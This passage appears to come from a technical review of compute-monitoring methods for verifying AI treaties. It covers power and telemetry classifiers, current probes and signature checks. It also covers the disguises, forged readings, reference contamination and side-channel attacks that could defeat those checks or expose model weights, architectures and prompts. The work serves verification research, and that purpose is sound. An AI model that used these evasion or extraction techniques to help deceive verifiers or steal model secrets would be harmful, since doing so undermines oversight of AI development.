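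The leave-one-strategy-out results are fairer, but the classifier has usually seen examples of related disguises, which still helps it. When training mixed with inference first appeared in round 3, the existing classifier caught about half of it. After the researchers added new features and refitted the classifier with other disguises from the same round, it caught at least 87 per cent of the disguise they left out.

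Under a treaty, the operator could choose a disguise after the verifier had settled on a classifier, so the existing classifier's results are a better guide to how well it would detect a new kind of disguise on first use. These results improved considerably by round 4, when the classifier caught at least 71 per cent of cases of each new strategy. The earlier rounds therefore appear to have made it harder to evade with a new disguise.

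Rahman and Tajdari emphasize the mean detection rate, which was 95.2 per cent in the leave-one-strategy-out test across the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. But an operator would not pick a disguise at random. The classifier caught only 59.1 per cent of training that kept the chip lightly loaded, 80.4 per cent of training that continually regulated its own activity and 87.3 per cent of training diluted with inference.

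All three disguises slow training down. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the slowdown would be prohibitive for a large run, but they report detection rates for the disguises without measurements of the slowdown. Some of their programs left the chip idle for up to 95 per cent of the time. At that extreme, training would take about 20 times as long.

Training spread over several chips was the easiest to detect, at 99.6 per cent or better even when the classifier had no examples of the particular disguise. The researchers attribute this to data traffic between the chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, the direct connection between chips in a server, so the classifier presumably detects the traffic through its effects on power and activity. This is the most encouraging result for a treaty, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take decades on one chip, so a developer would need to use many.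 However, the tests covered only four families of disguise on single servers with up to eight chips, and a large run would use hundreds or thousands of chips in many servers.

### When the operator has a copy of the classifier

In round 5 the evader could inspect the inner workings of the round 4 classifier. The most successful white-box program escaped it 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari then refitted the classifier and repeated the leave-one-strategy-out test. It caught 87.4 per cent of disguised full fine-tuning but only 42.6 per cent of disguised LoRA, whose small updates leave little trace amid a lot of other work.

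The 42.6 per cent figure probably overstates how well the classifier would do against a real white-box adversary, because the evader had studied only the old classifier, not the refitted one. An operator with a copy of the refitted version could study that one too. Rahman and Tajdari say more rounds are needed to find out whether the classifier eventually becomes hard to beat or an evader with inside access can always evade it.

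If the misses were random, even a detection rate of 43 per cent would make a chip stand out over many windows. But that rate is an average over three programs, and the classifier may have detected one of them often and another hardly at all.

The evaders also had fewer tools than a state would. All their disguises were programs in PyTorch, a standard software package for AI. Rahman and Tajdari did not test custom kernels, low-level routines that run directly on the chip and would give an operator finer control over it.

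### Forged and replayed readings

All these results assume that no one has falsified the counter readings. A cloud company that reads the counters itself can usually assume this, so it could start using a classifier like this one now if it could tolerate the false alarms.

A treaty verifier can't make the same assumption, because the operator could replay old readings. The operator could also reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

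An independent meter would expose crude forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug for 49 of their runs and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. During ordinary work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported, on top of a constant 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The fit was loose, with a typical error of 38 watts, and a plug can check only one of the nine counters.

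Several disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which showed up in power measurements at the plug but not in the chip's counters. The gap between wall power and chip power grew to 180–230 watts under these disguises, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### Three hardware guarantees

To monitor a party that owns its chips, Rahman and Tajdari require three guarantees from the hardware:

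- The monitoring software reads the sensors by a route that the owner cannot alter.
- The chip signs its readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents replay.
- The chip runs only an approved version of the monitoring software and the classifier.

To prevent replay, the verifier can send the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns its readings with a signature calculated from both the readings and the number. Only the private key inside the chip can produce this signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An old recording would fail because its signature was calculated from an old number.

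Each guarantee depends on the others. If the owner can change a reading before the chip signs it, the chip will put a valid signature on a false reading. If the owner can replace the classifier, it can install one that labels everything as inference.

Parts of this already exist in Nvidia's products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes how a chip derives a signing key from a secret fixed in its hardware and from measurements of its firmware. The chip uses this key to sign a report that identifies its firmware and driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that a remote party can verify the software loaded at launch on the newer Blackwell chips in a similar way. These signatures can show that a genuine chip started up with approved software, but not how much power it drew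 afterwards.

Nvidia also offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which collects telemetry from large numbers of chips. Once a day or on request, it makes a signed check of each chip's firmware and configuration. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. It does not cover the power and activity readings, which come from a program on the owner's server. Nvidia announced the software as an optional service that customers install themselves. It is meant to help owners look after their chips, and an owner who wanted to deceive a verifier could interfere with it.

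A protected route from the sensors to the signature is still missing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline a chip with such a route in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chip would have its own activity meters, a secure area to collect the measurements and a private key to sign them. They list forged measurements among the likely attacks and consider protection against tampering by states an open problem.

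That caution is justified. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what its confidential computing is meant to withstand, and that researchers have already broken it at low cost. A state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to attack them.

### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues propose a test that a verifier could use without trusting either the server or the chip. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the reply, which will take longer if the chip is busy with something else.

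They built three puzzles that measure how busy a chip is. One requires the chip to find an input whose hash, a scrambled number that is easy to calculate but hard to predict, falls below a target. The chip can only guess, and if each guess succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p guesses on average. The actual number varies widely by luck, so the verifier has to time many replies. Another puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so its timing is much steadier.

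The remaining puzzle uses matrix multiplication, so it competes with AI work for the same circuits. The verifier can check whether AB = C without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random vector v and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. For the experiment's matrices, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 1/2,000 as many operations as the full multiplication. The chip took longer to reply when it was also running a language model, and larger models caused longer delays.

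A separate test checks whether the chip's memory is free. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Running a model with 72 billion weights forced some of the data out of memory and caused a visible delay. The test barely slows other work, whereas the continuous puzzles noticeably slow the chip.

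None of this distinguishes training from inference. All the language models in the experiments were running inference, and the tests showed only that the chip was busy or its memory was full. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for raising an alarm and measured no error rates. Their design also accepts answers from any chip of the same model, so an operator with a few undeclared chips could use them to answer in place of the chips that were training.

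The memory test might be more useful for restricting a chip than for identifying its work. With 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes occupied, 20 remain. Ordinary full training with Adam at 32-bit precision needs 16 bytes per weight, so a single chip could train a model of at most 1.25 billion weights, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. It could run inference on a model of up to 10 billion weights at 16-bit precision. An operator could get around this limit by splitting a larger model across many chips, but the traffic between them would be harder to hide.

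To tell whether a chip in normal use is training, a verifier still needs a reading the operator cannot forge. Power is probably the easiest of the nine counters to measure with an external probe.

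## Classifiers that read current measured outside the chip

The operator's software can't forge or replay the readings of a sensor that the verifier clamps around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this way of detecting training on a single chip in September 2026. This method is more demanding for both sides than telemetry, because the verifier has to install equipment in the operator's building and protect it from interference, and the operator has to accept a sensor that might also pick up its secrets.

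### What a current probe measures

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil of wire that closes into a loop around the cable. Current in the cable produces a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

v = −M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is how fast the current is changing, and M is a constant that depends on the shape of the coil. An integrator circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. The coil is simple enough to make by hand. *A concise 40 T pulse magnet for condensed matter experiments* (2024) describes winding insulated wire around a rod, slipping the coil off and wrapping it around the conductor.

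Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to frequencies from 34 hertz (cycles per second) to 30 megahertz. It detects ripple in the current but not the average, because a steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage. A verifier therefore could not use it to calculate how much energy a chip had consumed. This matters little for recognizing training, since average power is a poor indicator of it. The *Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), a manual on particle accelerators, explains the same limitation in particle-beam sensors and describes another type of sensor that avoids it.

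A training step that repeats once a second is also too slow for the probe to pick up directly. But the faster ripples grow and shrink as the chip moves through the phases of each step, so their strength follows the step's rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp track this strength with an envelope, which is the ripple's root-mean-square value in successive 2-millisecond slices.

Kimpson, who used the same kind of probe and chip, points out that the probe misses any current the chip draws through its slot in the server. The probe also doesn't record voltage, so it measures current rather than power.

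A more serious difficulty is that many data-centre chips have no power cable to clamp. The H200 NVL in these experiments is a card that plugs into a server, much like a desktop graphics card. The H100s and H200s in large training clusters are mostly modules that draw their power through a shared circuit board. A verifier would have to build sensors into the board or measure several chips together, and neither study tried either approach.

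### Protecting the probe

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how to protect a verifier's equipment in a building owned by a hostile state. It is mainly about devices that monitor network traffic, but the same measures could protect a current probe. They include cameras, guards and unannounced inspections by people from several organizations, who would also watch one another. The electronics could also be set in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' exact arrangement, which would be very hard to reproduce once the device had been opened.

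Inspectors would not have to check every probe. If the operator has altered a share p of them and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a hidden run uses 1,000 of a facility's 10,000 chips, and the operator has altered the probe on each of them. Checking 44 probes would give inspectors a 99 per cent chance of discovering the alteration, provided they always recognize an altered probe. They would also have to examine the wiring, since a device between the probe and the chip could change the current the probe measures.

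### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work at about 10 million samples a second. They used 17 open language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before each update. They also recorded 25 non-AI cases, including sorting, copying memory, bare matrix multiplications and an idle chip. Ten recordings of each case gave 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work.

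The test is demanding in one respect, because each model ran inference with the same batch size and text length as in training, so the two recordings differed only in the task. But all the inference consisted of forward passes over complete texts, as in prefill, with no decode. A commercial server spends much of its time decoding, so the study gives little idea of how often the classifier would raise false alarms there.

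Gargiulo and Kulp calculated 30 features for each recording, none of which depends on the overall size of the current. Of these, 22 describe how the ripple divides among frequencies. They include the share of the total in each of 14 frequency bands:

share of a band = signal power in that band ÷ signal power in all bands

The other eight features mostly describe the envelope, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. Two random forests, applied one after the other, then classify each recording, as in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study.

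The forests' classifications were 97 per cent correct on language models that were not in their training data. Labelling everything as training would have been correct 55 per cent of the time. The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.955. It gives equal weight to training, inference and non-AI work, even though the collection contains three times as much training as inference.

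Kimpson later repeated the analysis on the same recordings, using 25 similar features and 200,000 samples a second, and reached 91 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp still got 95 per cent at about 150,000 samples a second, so the lower sampling rate alone does not explain the drop. The 97 per cent therefore seems to depend partly on how the signal is processed.

### The trace left by an optimizer update

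The probe picks up similar signals from the forward and backward passes, but during the memory-bound optimizer update the signal becomes much quieter and its mix of frequencies changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training are easiest to tell apart below 200 hertz. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz contributed only 1.5 per cent of the signal's power during the update, and less than 0.5 per cent during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. Similarly, Kimpson found that 99.3 per cent of the variation in a training recording was below 20 kilohertz.

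Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete update. For three of the larger models, Gargiulo and Kulp had to shorten the gradient accumulation cycle to fit it into five seconds. A real run might update less often, so some five-second recordings would contain no update at all. The dip during an update may also be shorter in large runs, because developers often divide the optimizer's work so that each chip updates only a fraction of the weights. But the pauses to exchange gradients would add other dips.

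### Four disguises

To test how an operator might evade the classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. They tried four general strategies on all 17 models: splitting the optimizer update into smaller parts, slowing the chip down (throttling), mixing training steps with decoy inference (dilution), and dilution with LoRA. They also "hardened" the classifier by adding disguised recordings to the examples it learned from.

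| Disguise | Detection before hardening | Hardened, disguise not in the examples | Hardened with all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

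The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average detection rate, based on the variation among the 17 models. The range for diluted LoRA is 48 to 88 per cent, so the hardened classifier might be missing anywhere from about an eighth to about half of it.

Hardening made a large difference even when the examples left out the disguise being tested. But the disguises were closely related, as in the telemetry study. When the researchers left out dilution, for example, the classifier still had examples of diluted LoRA. A disguise that works differently might evade the classifier more often.

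### A rule for very short updates

In diluted LoRA, the optimizer update takes up only about 1 per cent of the recording, or some 50 milliseconds. Most of the forest's features describe the whole five seconds, so such a short event hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the deepest dip in the signal:

depth = 1 − (lowest average strength over any 20 milliseconds ÷ median strength)

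Forward and backward passes are fairly level and give a depth close to 0, whereas recordings of diluted LoRA typically reached about 0.68. An idle chip can also cause a dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kilohertz. Idle periods fail this requirement because they are mainly high-frequency noise. If a recording meets both requirements, the rule changes its label from inference to training.

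The rule raised detection of diluted LoRA from 48–88 per cent to 98–100 per cent, with no examples of diluted LoRA in the forest's training data. This is weaker evidence than a test on a new disguise, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise the forest missed, though they set the required depth using only ordinary recordings.

Gargiulo and Kulp chose the smallest depth at which the rule relabelled none of their 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings. For a fairer test, they set the depth using some of the recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. The false-alarm rate then rose by 0.6 percentage points for the original classifier, 2.5 points for the one hardened against the other three disguises, and 1.4 points for the one tested on new models.

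The detection rate of 98–100 per cent comes with a 2.5-point increase in the false-alarm rate. In a million recordings of permitted work, that would mean 25,000 more false alarms than the forest already raises.

A commercial inference service could produce even more. Decode, like the optimizer update, is limited by memory speed, so a server that switches between prefill and decode might produce similar dips. The study included no recordings of decode, so it couldn't test whether the rule would confuse the two kinds of dip. Hardening a classifier may also cause more false alarms. When Kimpson refitted the hardened forest and tried it on permitted prefill from a separate experiment, it labelled every recording as training.

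### What the disguises cost

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much the disguises slowed training on four of the models, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning. Diluted LoRA reduced training speed by 34 to 69 per cent, and the other disguises reduced it by 28 to 56 per cent. A run takes 1.4 times as long with a 28 per cent reduction and 3.3 times as long with a 69 per cent reduction.

The figures for diluted LoRA probably understate the loss of speed. LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning, so an operator who wanted to use LoRA anyway would lose more speed by disguising it. The loss also varied considerably among the four models. It was 69 per cent on the smallest, which has 4 billion weights, and 34 per cent on the largest, which activates only part of its network for each token.

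Scher and Thiergart worried that an operator could make training look like inference by slowing it by about 20 per cent, which a state could easily tolerate. All the disguises tested here had a larger performance penalty, and the classifier with the added rule caught nearly all of them. This is some evidence against the worry, but Gargiulo and Kulp present their disguises as a first set, not a thorough attempt at evasion, and they did not look for the working disguise with the smallest penalty. A state with enough spare chips could also accept a 69 per cent penalty if the disguise were reliable.

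### Comparison with telemetry

Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48–88 per cent for diluted LoRA with the 42.6 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari report for the hardest disguise in their telemetry study. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that a faster sensor makes this kind of evasion substantially more difficult. They may be right, but these two figures aren't enough to show it.

The telemetry figure comes from tests against a white-box adversary, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp do not report tuning their disguises against the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari used 93 training programs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference programs and 19 non-AI programs on nine kinds of chip, while Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and, for each language model, one kind of inference. In this comparison, the telemetry classifier also used windows of 15 to 60 seconds, while Gargiulo and Kulp's used 5-second windows. Measuring how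 much the faster sensor helps would require recording the same programs on the same chip with both methods.

### What else the signal can reveal

Security researchers use similar sensors to steal information about AI models. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that power and electromagnetic signals can reveal a model's architecture, parameters and input data. An operator could therefore reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector make high-speed recordings of its chips. How reasonable the refusal is depends on which secrets the operator wants to protect, because different secrets take very different measurements to extract.

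The attacks that recover weights or text have used extremely fast sensors close to the chip. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image network on a small Nvidia chip by placing a probe over the bare silicon and taking 20 billion samples a second. In exploratory work, they also detected signals from language models on a desktop graphics card from a metre away.

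Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, studied a language model with 1 billion weights running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. A probe directly under the processor took about 500 million samples a second. They could identify with 97 per cent accuracy which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model was generating, and recover the gist of users' prompts.

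A sensor on a power cable should pick up less of this detail, because components on the card smooth the current between the cable and the chip. None of these attacks involved a data-centre chip. They give an operator reason to be cautious about a 10-megahertz probe, but they do not show that such a probe could reveal users' conversations.

A model's architecture is much easier to obtain. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor next to a graphics card's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. The signal dropped sharply whenever the card finished one operation and waited to start the next, so they could separate the operations and identify each one. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the numbers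 being processed, so it did not expose the inputs.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used equipment that fits in a backpack to reconstruct model architectures from the radio emissions of consumer graphics cards up to 6 metres away. They did not need to reach the cable. Operators who admit inspectors to a data centre therefore take some risk of revealing their architectures, even if the inspectors never attach a probe.

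### Whether a slower probe would help

Since almost all the useful signal is below 20 kilohertz, a verifier might be able to use a much slower probe. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings of ordinary work to 38,000 samples a second, 256 times fewer than before. This preserves frequencies up to 19 kilohertz, because recording a frequency takes at least two samples per cycle. Accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. At two bytes per sample, the slower rate would cut the data from about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to less than 7 gigabytes. An electronic filter ahead of the recorder could block higher frequencies, so the operator could be sure that they weren't being recorded.

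Such a probe would be far too slow for the known attacks on weights and text. Its low sampling rate would protect the architecture much less, because 38,000 samples a second is close to the rate Maia and colleagues used. They expected anything slower to miss brief operations, but later attacks have succeeded at far lower rates.

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) recovered thousands of architectures, including one with 152 layers, from 1,000 energy readings a second on general-purpose processors. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only seven power and temperature readings a second from a data-centre chip. It identified which of four families a language model belonged to with 89 per cent accuracy on average, and could then tell apart versions with different numbers of layers. Because it chooses from a short list of known models, it would reveal less about an unfamiliar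 design. Nvidia responded that customers with sensitive work should disable telemetry, which is hard to reconcile with using telemetry for verification.

Slowing the probe probably can't remove this conflict, because the timing that reveals training also depends on the model. For example, a larger model takes longer per step if everything else stays the same.

A probe that took only several hundred samples a second might be a better compromise, because the phases of training differ most below 200 hertz. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested nothing slower than 38,000 samples a second, and they tested their lower rates only on undisguised work. Their rule for very short updates recognizes idle periods partly by high-frequency noise, including a tone at 500 kilohertz, which a slow probe would not record. The rule would need adjusting, and it might then detect diluted LoRA less often or raise more false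 alarms.

The verifier could also analyse the signal inside a sealed device and release only the results. Thirty features, stored as 32-bit numbers and sent every five seconds, come to 192 bits a second. Even these might reveal sensitive information, since one is the rate at which the training step repeats. A device that reported only "training" or "not training" would reveal less, but the operator would want proof that it kept no recordings, and the verifier would want proof that the operator had not tampered with it.

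Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings, so other researchers could measure how much confidential information these contain. They could try to identify the 17 models at each sampling rate and compare the results with how well the classifier detects training at that rate.

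## Checking power draw against recordings of approved work

Classifiers trained on labelled examples do worst on work unlike those examples, and a state that wants to cheat can develop such work in secret. A verifier can avoid part of this problem with a signature check, which means recording a chip's power draw while it does work the agreement allows, then raising an alarm whenever the power draw stops matching those recordings. This tests whether the chip is doing the declared work rather than whether it is training, so it needs no examples of training.

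The check is useful only if the operator has to declare everything it runs. As Kimpson points out, unusual behaviour is hard to detect when the permitted behaviour is open-ended. An agreement can limit the permitted behaviour by treating all undeclared work as a discrepancy.

### Inspectors with temporary access

Scher and Thiergart proposed the signature check because they doubted what they call the default approach, in which one country trains a classifier on examples from its own chips and applies it to another country's chips. The other country may use different models and software, or even chips of its own design. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a related problem in earlier research on classifying workloads, where researchers mostly generated their labelled examples themselves, probably with more standardized software and data than real users would.

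The default approach also gives a cheating operator a lot of freedom, because disguised training only has to look unlike training. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training keeps a chip 40 per cent busy and inference keeps it 20 per cent busy. The operator could match inference by training at half speed, and a state might well accept that slowdown.

In this procedure, the operator runs its most common approved workloads while inspectors read the code and record the chips' power draw, network traffic or other activity. The inspectors then give up access to the code and monitor only the measurements. If these stop matching the recordings, the inspectors look at the code again and find either a violation or a new kind of permitted work to record. To escape detection, hidden training has to resemble one of a few particular workloads on particular chips.

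Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run inference on a small number of popular models, so a modest set of recordings might cover most of a facility. They also expect the measurements to depend little on what users ask, so questions about sport should produce much the same readings as questions about cybersecurity put to the same model. The operator could therefore record the model answering harmless questions and keep its sensitive work private.

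The inspectors would still see the code, which may be a state secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with home, perhaps until what they had learned was out of date. They also acknowledge that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips are running, but still think the method could be ready in under two years.

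In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on similar chips of its own, in a secure facility. The operator then cannot train during the recording, but the recordings are useful only if the operator's chips draw power in much the same way. The verifier's chips might also contain a backdoor, a hidden function that changes how they behave when the verifier uses them. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could look for this by modelling how the chips should behave.

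They identify another weakness, which applies regardless of where the recordings come from. An operator might find a way to do the declared work faster while keeping its usual power signature, and use the time saved for something else. They leave open whether this is feasible.

### Templates for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* compares two ways for inspectors to confirm that a sealed object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In the attribute method, inspectors test for general properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. In the template method, they compare the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to checking many objects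 of the same type. A data centre that runs a few models on thousands of chips is a comparable case.

A template can be quite crude and still work. A system for verifying nuclear warheads, developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, uses only 16 numbers, each measuring the radiation in one energy range, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). In a blind test, another US system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and weapon components.

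The hard part is getting the first recording. If a state supplies a dummy as the reference warhead, inspectors will then approve other dummies. Yan and Glaser call this the method's most fundamental challenge. They suggest choosing the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles, which a state presumably needs to be real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile, and leaves the question open.

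Random selection would probably help less with AI chips, because a chip that is serving real customers can also be training a model at the same time, whereas a deployed warhead is either genuine or not.

Warhead researchers have made more progress on keeping the design secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that confirmed whether simple test objects matched a reference without revealing their shape or composition. A similar approach could be useful for AI, since recordings of a chip's current may reveal a model's architecture. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the template on punched cards and covering them with masks that expose only agreed totals. Inspectors could then gain confidence in the template by checking some of its features without seeing the rest.

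### Kimpson's recordings

Kimpson tested a signature check in November 2026 and found no earlier experiment that had built one on measurements from outside the chip. He clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200 NVL, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done, and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. Because the recordings were long, he could hide short episodes of training inside hours of ordinary work, which is closer to what a verifier would face than separate five-second recordings.

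All the AI work used a single language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and leaving the chip idle. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training, non-AI work and five kinds of disguised training:

- time-sharing, in which the chip alternates between training and inference;
- co-location, in which training and inference run as two programs at once;
- jitter and padding, which alter the timing of training steps;
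- a power cap, which limits how much power the chip can draw.

In the three co-location runs, training was meant to take a quarter, half or three-quarters of the chip's time. In the quarter and three-quarter runs, one program paused at times to keep to its share. In the half-share run, neither program paused, and the chip's own software switched between them. This run was the hardest to tell from declared work. It only halves the speed of training, so a patient state could accept the delay.

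### How an isolation forest finds unusual work

Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp. He then fitted an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, only to windows of declared work.

The program takes a sample of windows, picks a feature at random and splits the sample in two at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each part in the same way, up to a limit. A window that differs from the rest tends to end up alone after a few splits, while one that resembles many others takes longer to separate. Each sequence of splits forms a tree, and Kimpson's forest has 500 of them. To judge a new window, the program follows it through every tree and calculates

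score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. With 256 windows per tree, the default in scikit-learn, the software library that Kimpson used, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores about 0.71.

The reference has two parts. The fitting set, which the forest learns from, contained 340 windows of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle, or about 57 minutes in all. The calibration set, recorded on a different day, contained 170 windows of decode and 170 of idle. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 5 per cent of the calibration windows exceed. That score corresponds to just under 7 splits.

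### Detection with a complete reference

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9 per cent of windows for each of the other disguises, although the forest was fitted without any recordings of training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows. The detection rates are somewhat less reliable than the false-alarm rates, because Kimpson measured detection on recordings he had also used while developing the method.

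He then ran the check continuously over the test day, scoring a new, overlapping window every second. An alarm began when the check flagged three of five consecutive windows and ended after it flagged none of five in a row. The day's recordings included 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, during declared inference. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It still detected all 188 when Kimpson varied the calibration percentage from 1 to 10 per cent, or changed the alarm rule to anything from two windows out of three to five out of five.

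All 188 episodes used time-sharing. Kimpson recorded no short episodes of co-location, which is harder to detect, so it is unclear how quickly the check would catch it.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. Those 28 minutes were decode, and they produced no alarms. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of

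λ = 3.0 ÷ 0.475 = 6.3 alarms an hour

The result is therefore consistent with zero to about 150 false alarms per chip per day. A verifier would need a much longer test on a busy chip to know whether it could investigate every alarm.

### When declared work is missing

A signature check depends on its reference recordings. Kimpson tested what happens when inspectors leave some of the declared work out of the reference, and found that the result depends on which part of the reference lacks that work.

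| Fitting set | Calibration set | Hidden episodes | Declared work on the test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 detected | One false alarm |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | No false alarms |

When both sets contained only decode, idle periods looked so unusual that the alarm was on almost continuously. Kimpson calls this a loud failure: the monitor is useless, but inspectors would see immediately that something was wrong and could record the missing work.

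Adding idle to the calibration set but not the fitting set made the problem worse. Idle scored high because the forest had not learned it, so the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the check flagged none of the co-located windows. Prefill, which was also missing from the fitting set, no longer caused alarms because it too scored below the threshold. Kimpson calls this a silent failure because the monitor would seem to inspectors to be working perfectly.

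An inspector could cause this without anyone cheating, by carefully recording idle power draw and adding the recording to only one of the two sets.

### When the operator trains during the recording

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while inspectors record the reference. To simulate this, Kimpson added windows of undisguised training to the calibration set. The clean set had 340 windows, so 5 per cent of them, or 17, scored above the threshold. Adding 18 training windows brought the total to 358, of which 5 per cent is 17.9. The training windows alone filled the top 5 per cent, which pushed the threshold up to the edge of the training scores. Detection of the unthrottled run fell from 100 per cent to zero.

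Those 18 windows amount to 90 seconds of training in a recording of about half an hour. More generally, if n is the number of clean windows and α is the share allowed above the threshold, the number of training windows needed to fill that share is

k = nα ÷ (1 − α)

rounded up. For α of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, this gives 4, 18 and 38 windows, exactly the numbers at which Kimpson found that detection reached zero. A verifier who chooses a smaller α to reduce false alarms therefore makes contamination easier. At 1 per cent, 20 seconds of training was enough. Recording for longer does not help if the operator trains for the same share of the time.

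Contaminating the fitting set took more training and had less predictable effects. The forest learned the added training as declared work, so similar training no longer looked unusual. When 50 windows of undisguised training made up 7 per cent of the set, the check missed all of a separate full fine-tuning run but still caught all of a LoRA run. Training had to make up about 60 per cent of the set to hide the unthrottled run completely. Inspectors should notice training more easily when it fills more than half of the recording than when it lasts 90 seconds.

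Neither kind of contamination increased false alarms. Kimpson picked the added windows from his own ordinary training runs, so an operator who chose windows carefully might need fewer.

### Making the reference trustworthy

The most important precaution is for inspectors to witness the recording in a way that prevents the operator from training during it. Kimpson does not test how to do this, since all his recordings were his own honest runs. Finding a genuine reference warhead poses the same problem, and Scher and Thiergart question whether inspectors can know what code a chip is running. Baker and colleagues propose recording on the verifier's own chips, which would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how well such recordings would transfer to the operator's chips.

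Inspectors can also test the monitor after setting it up. Kimpson recommends running it on declared work that was not in the reference, to see whether the reference is missing anything, and on known training, to see whether the alarm goes off. When idle recordings were in the calibration set but not the reference, the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training windows, a failure that a single test on known training would have exposed.

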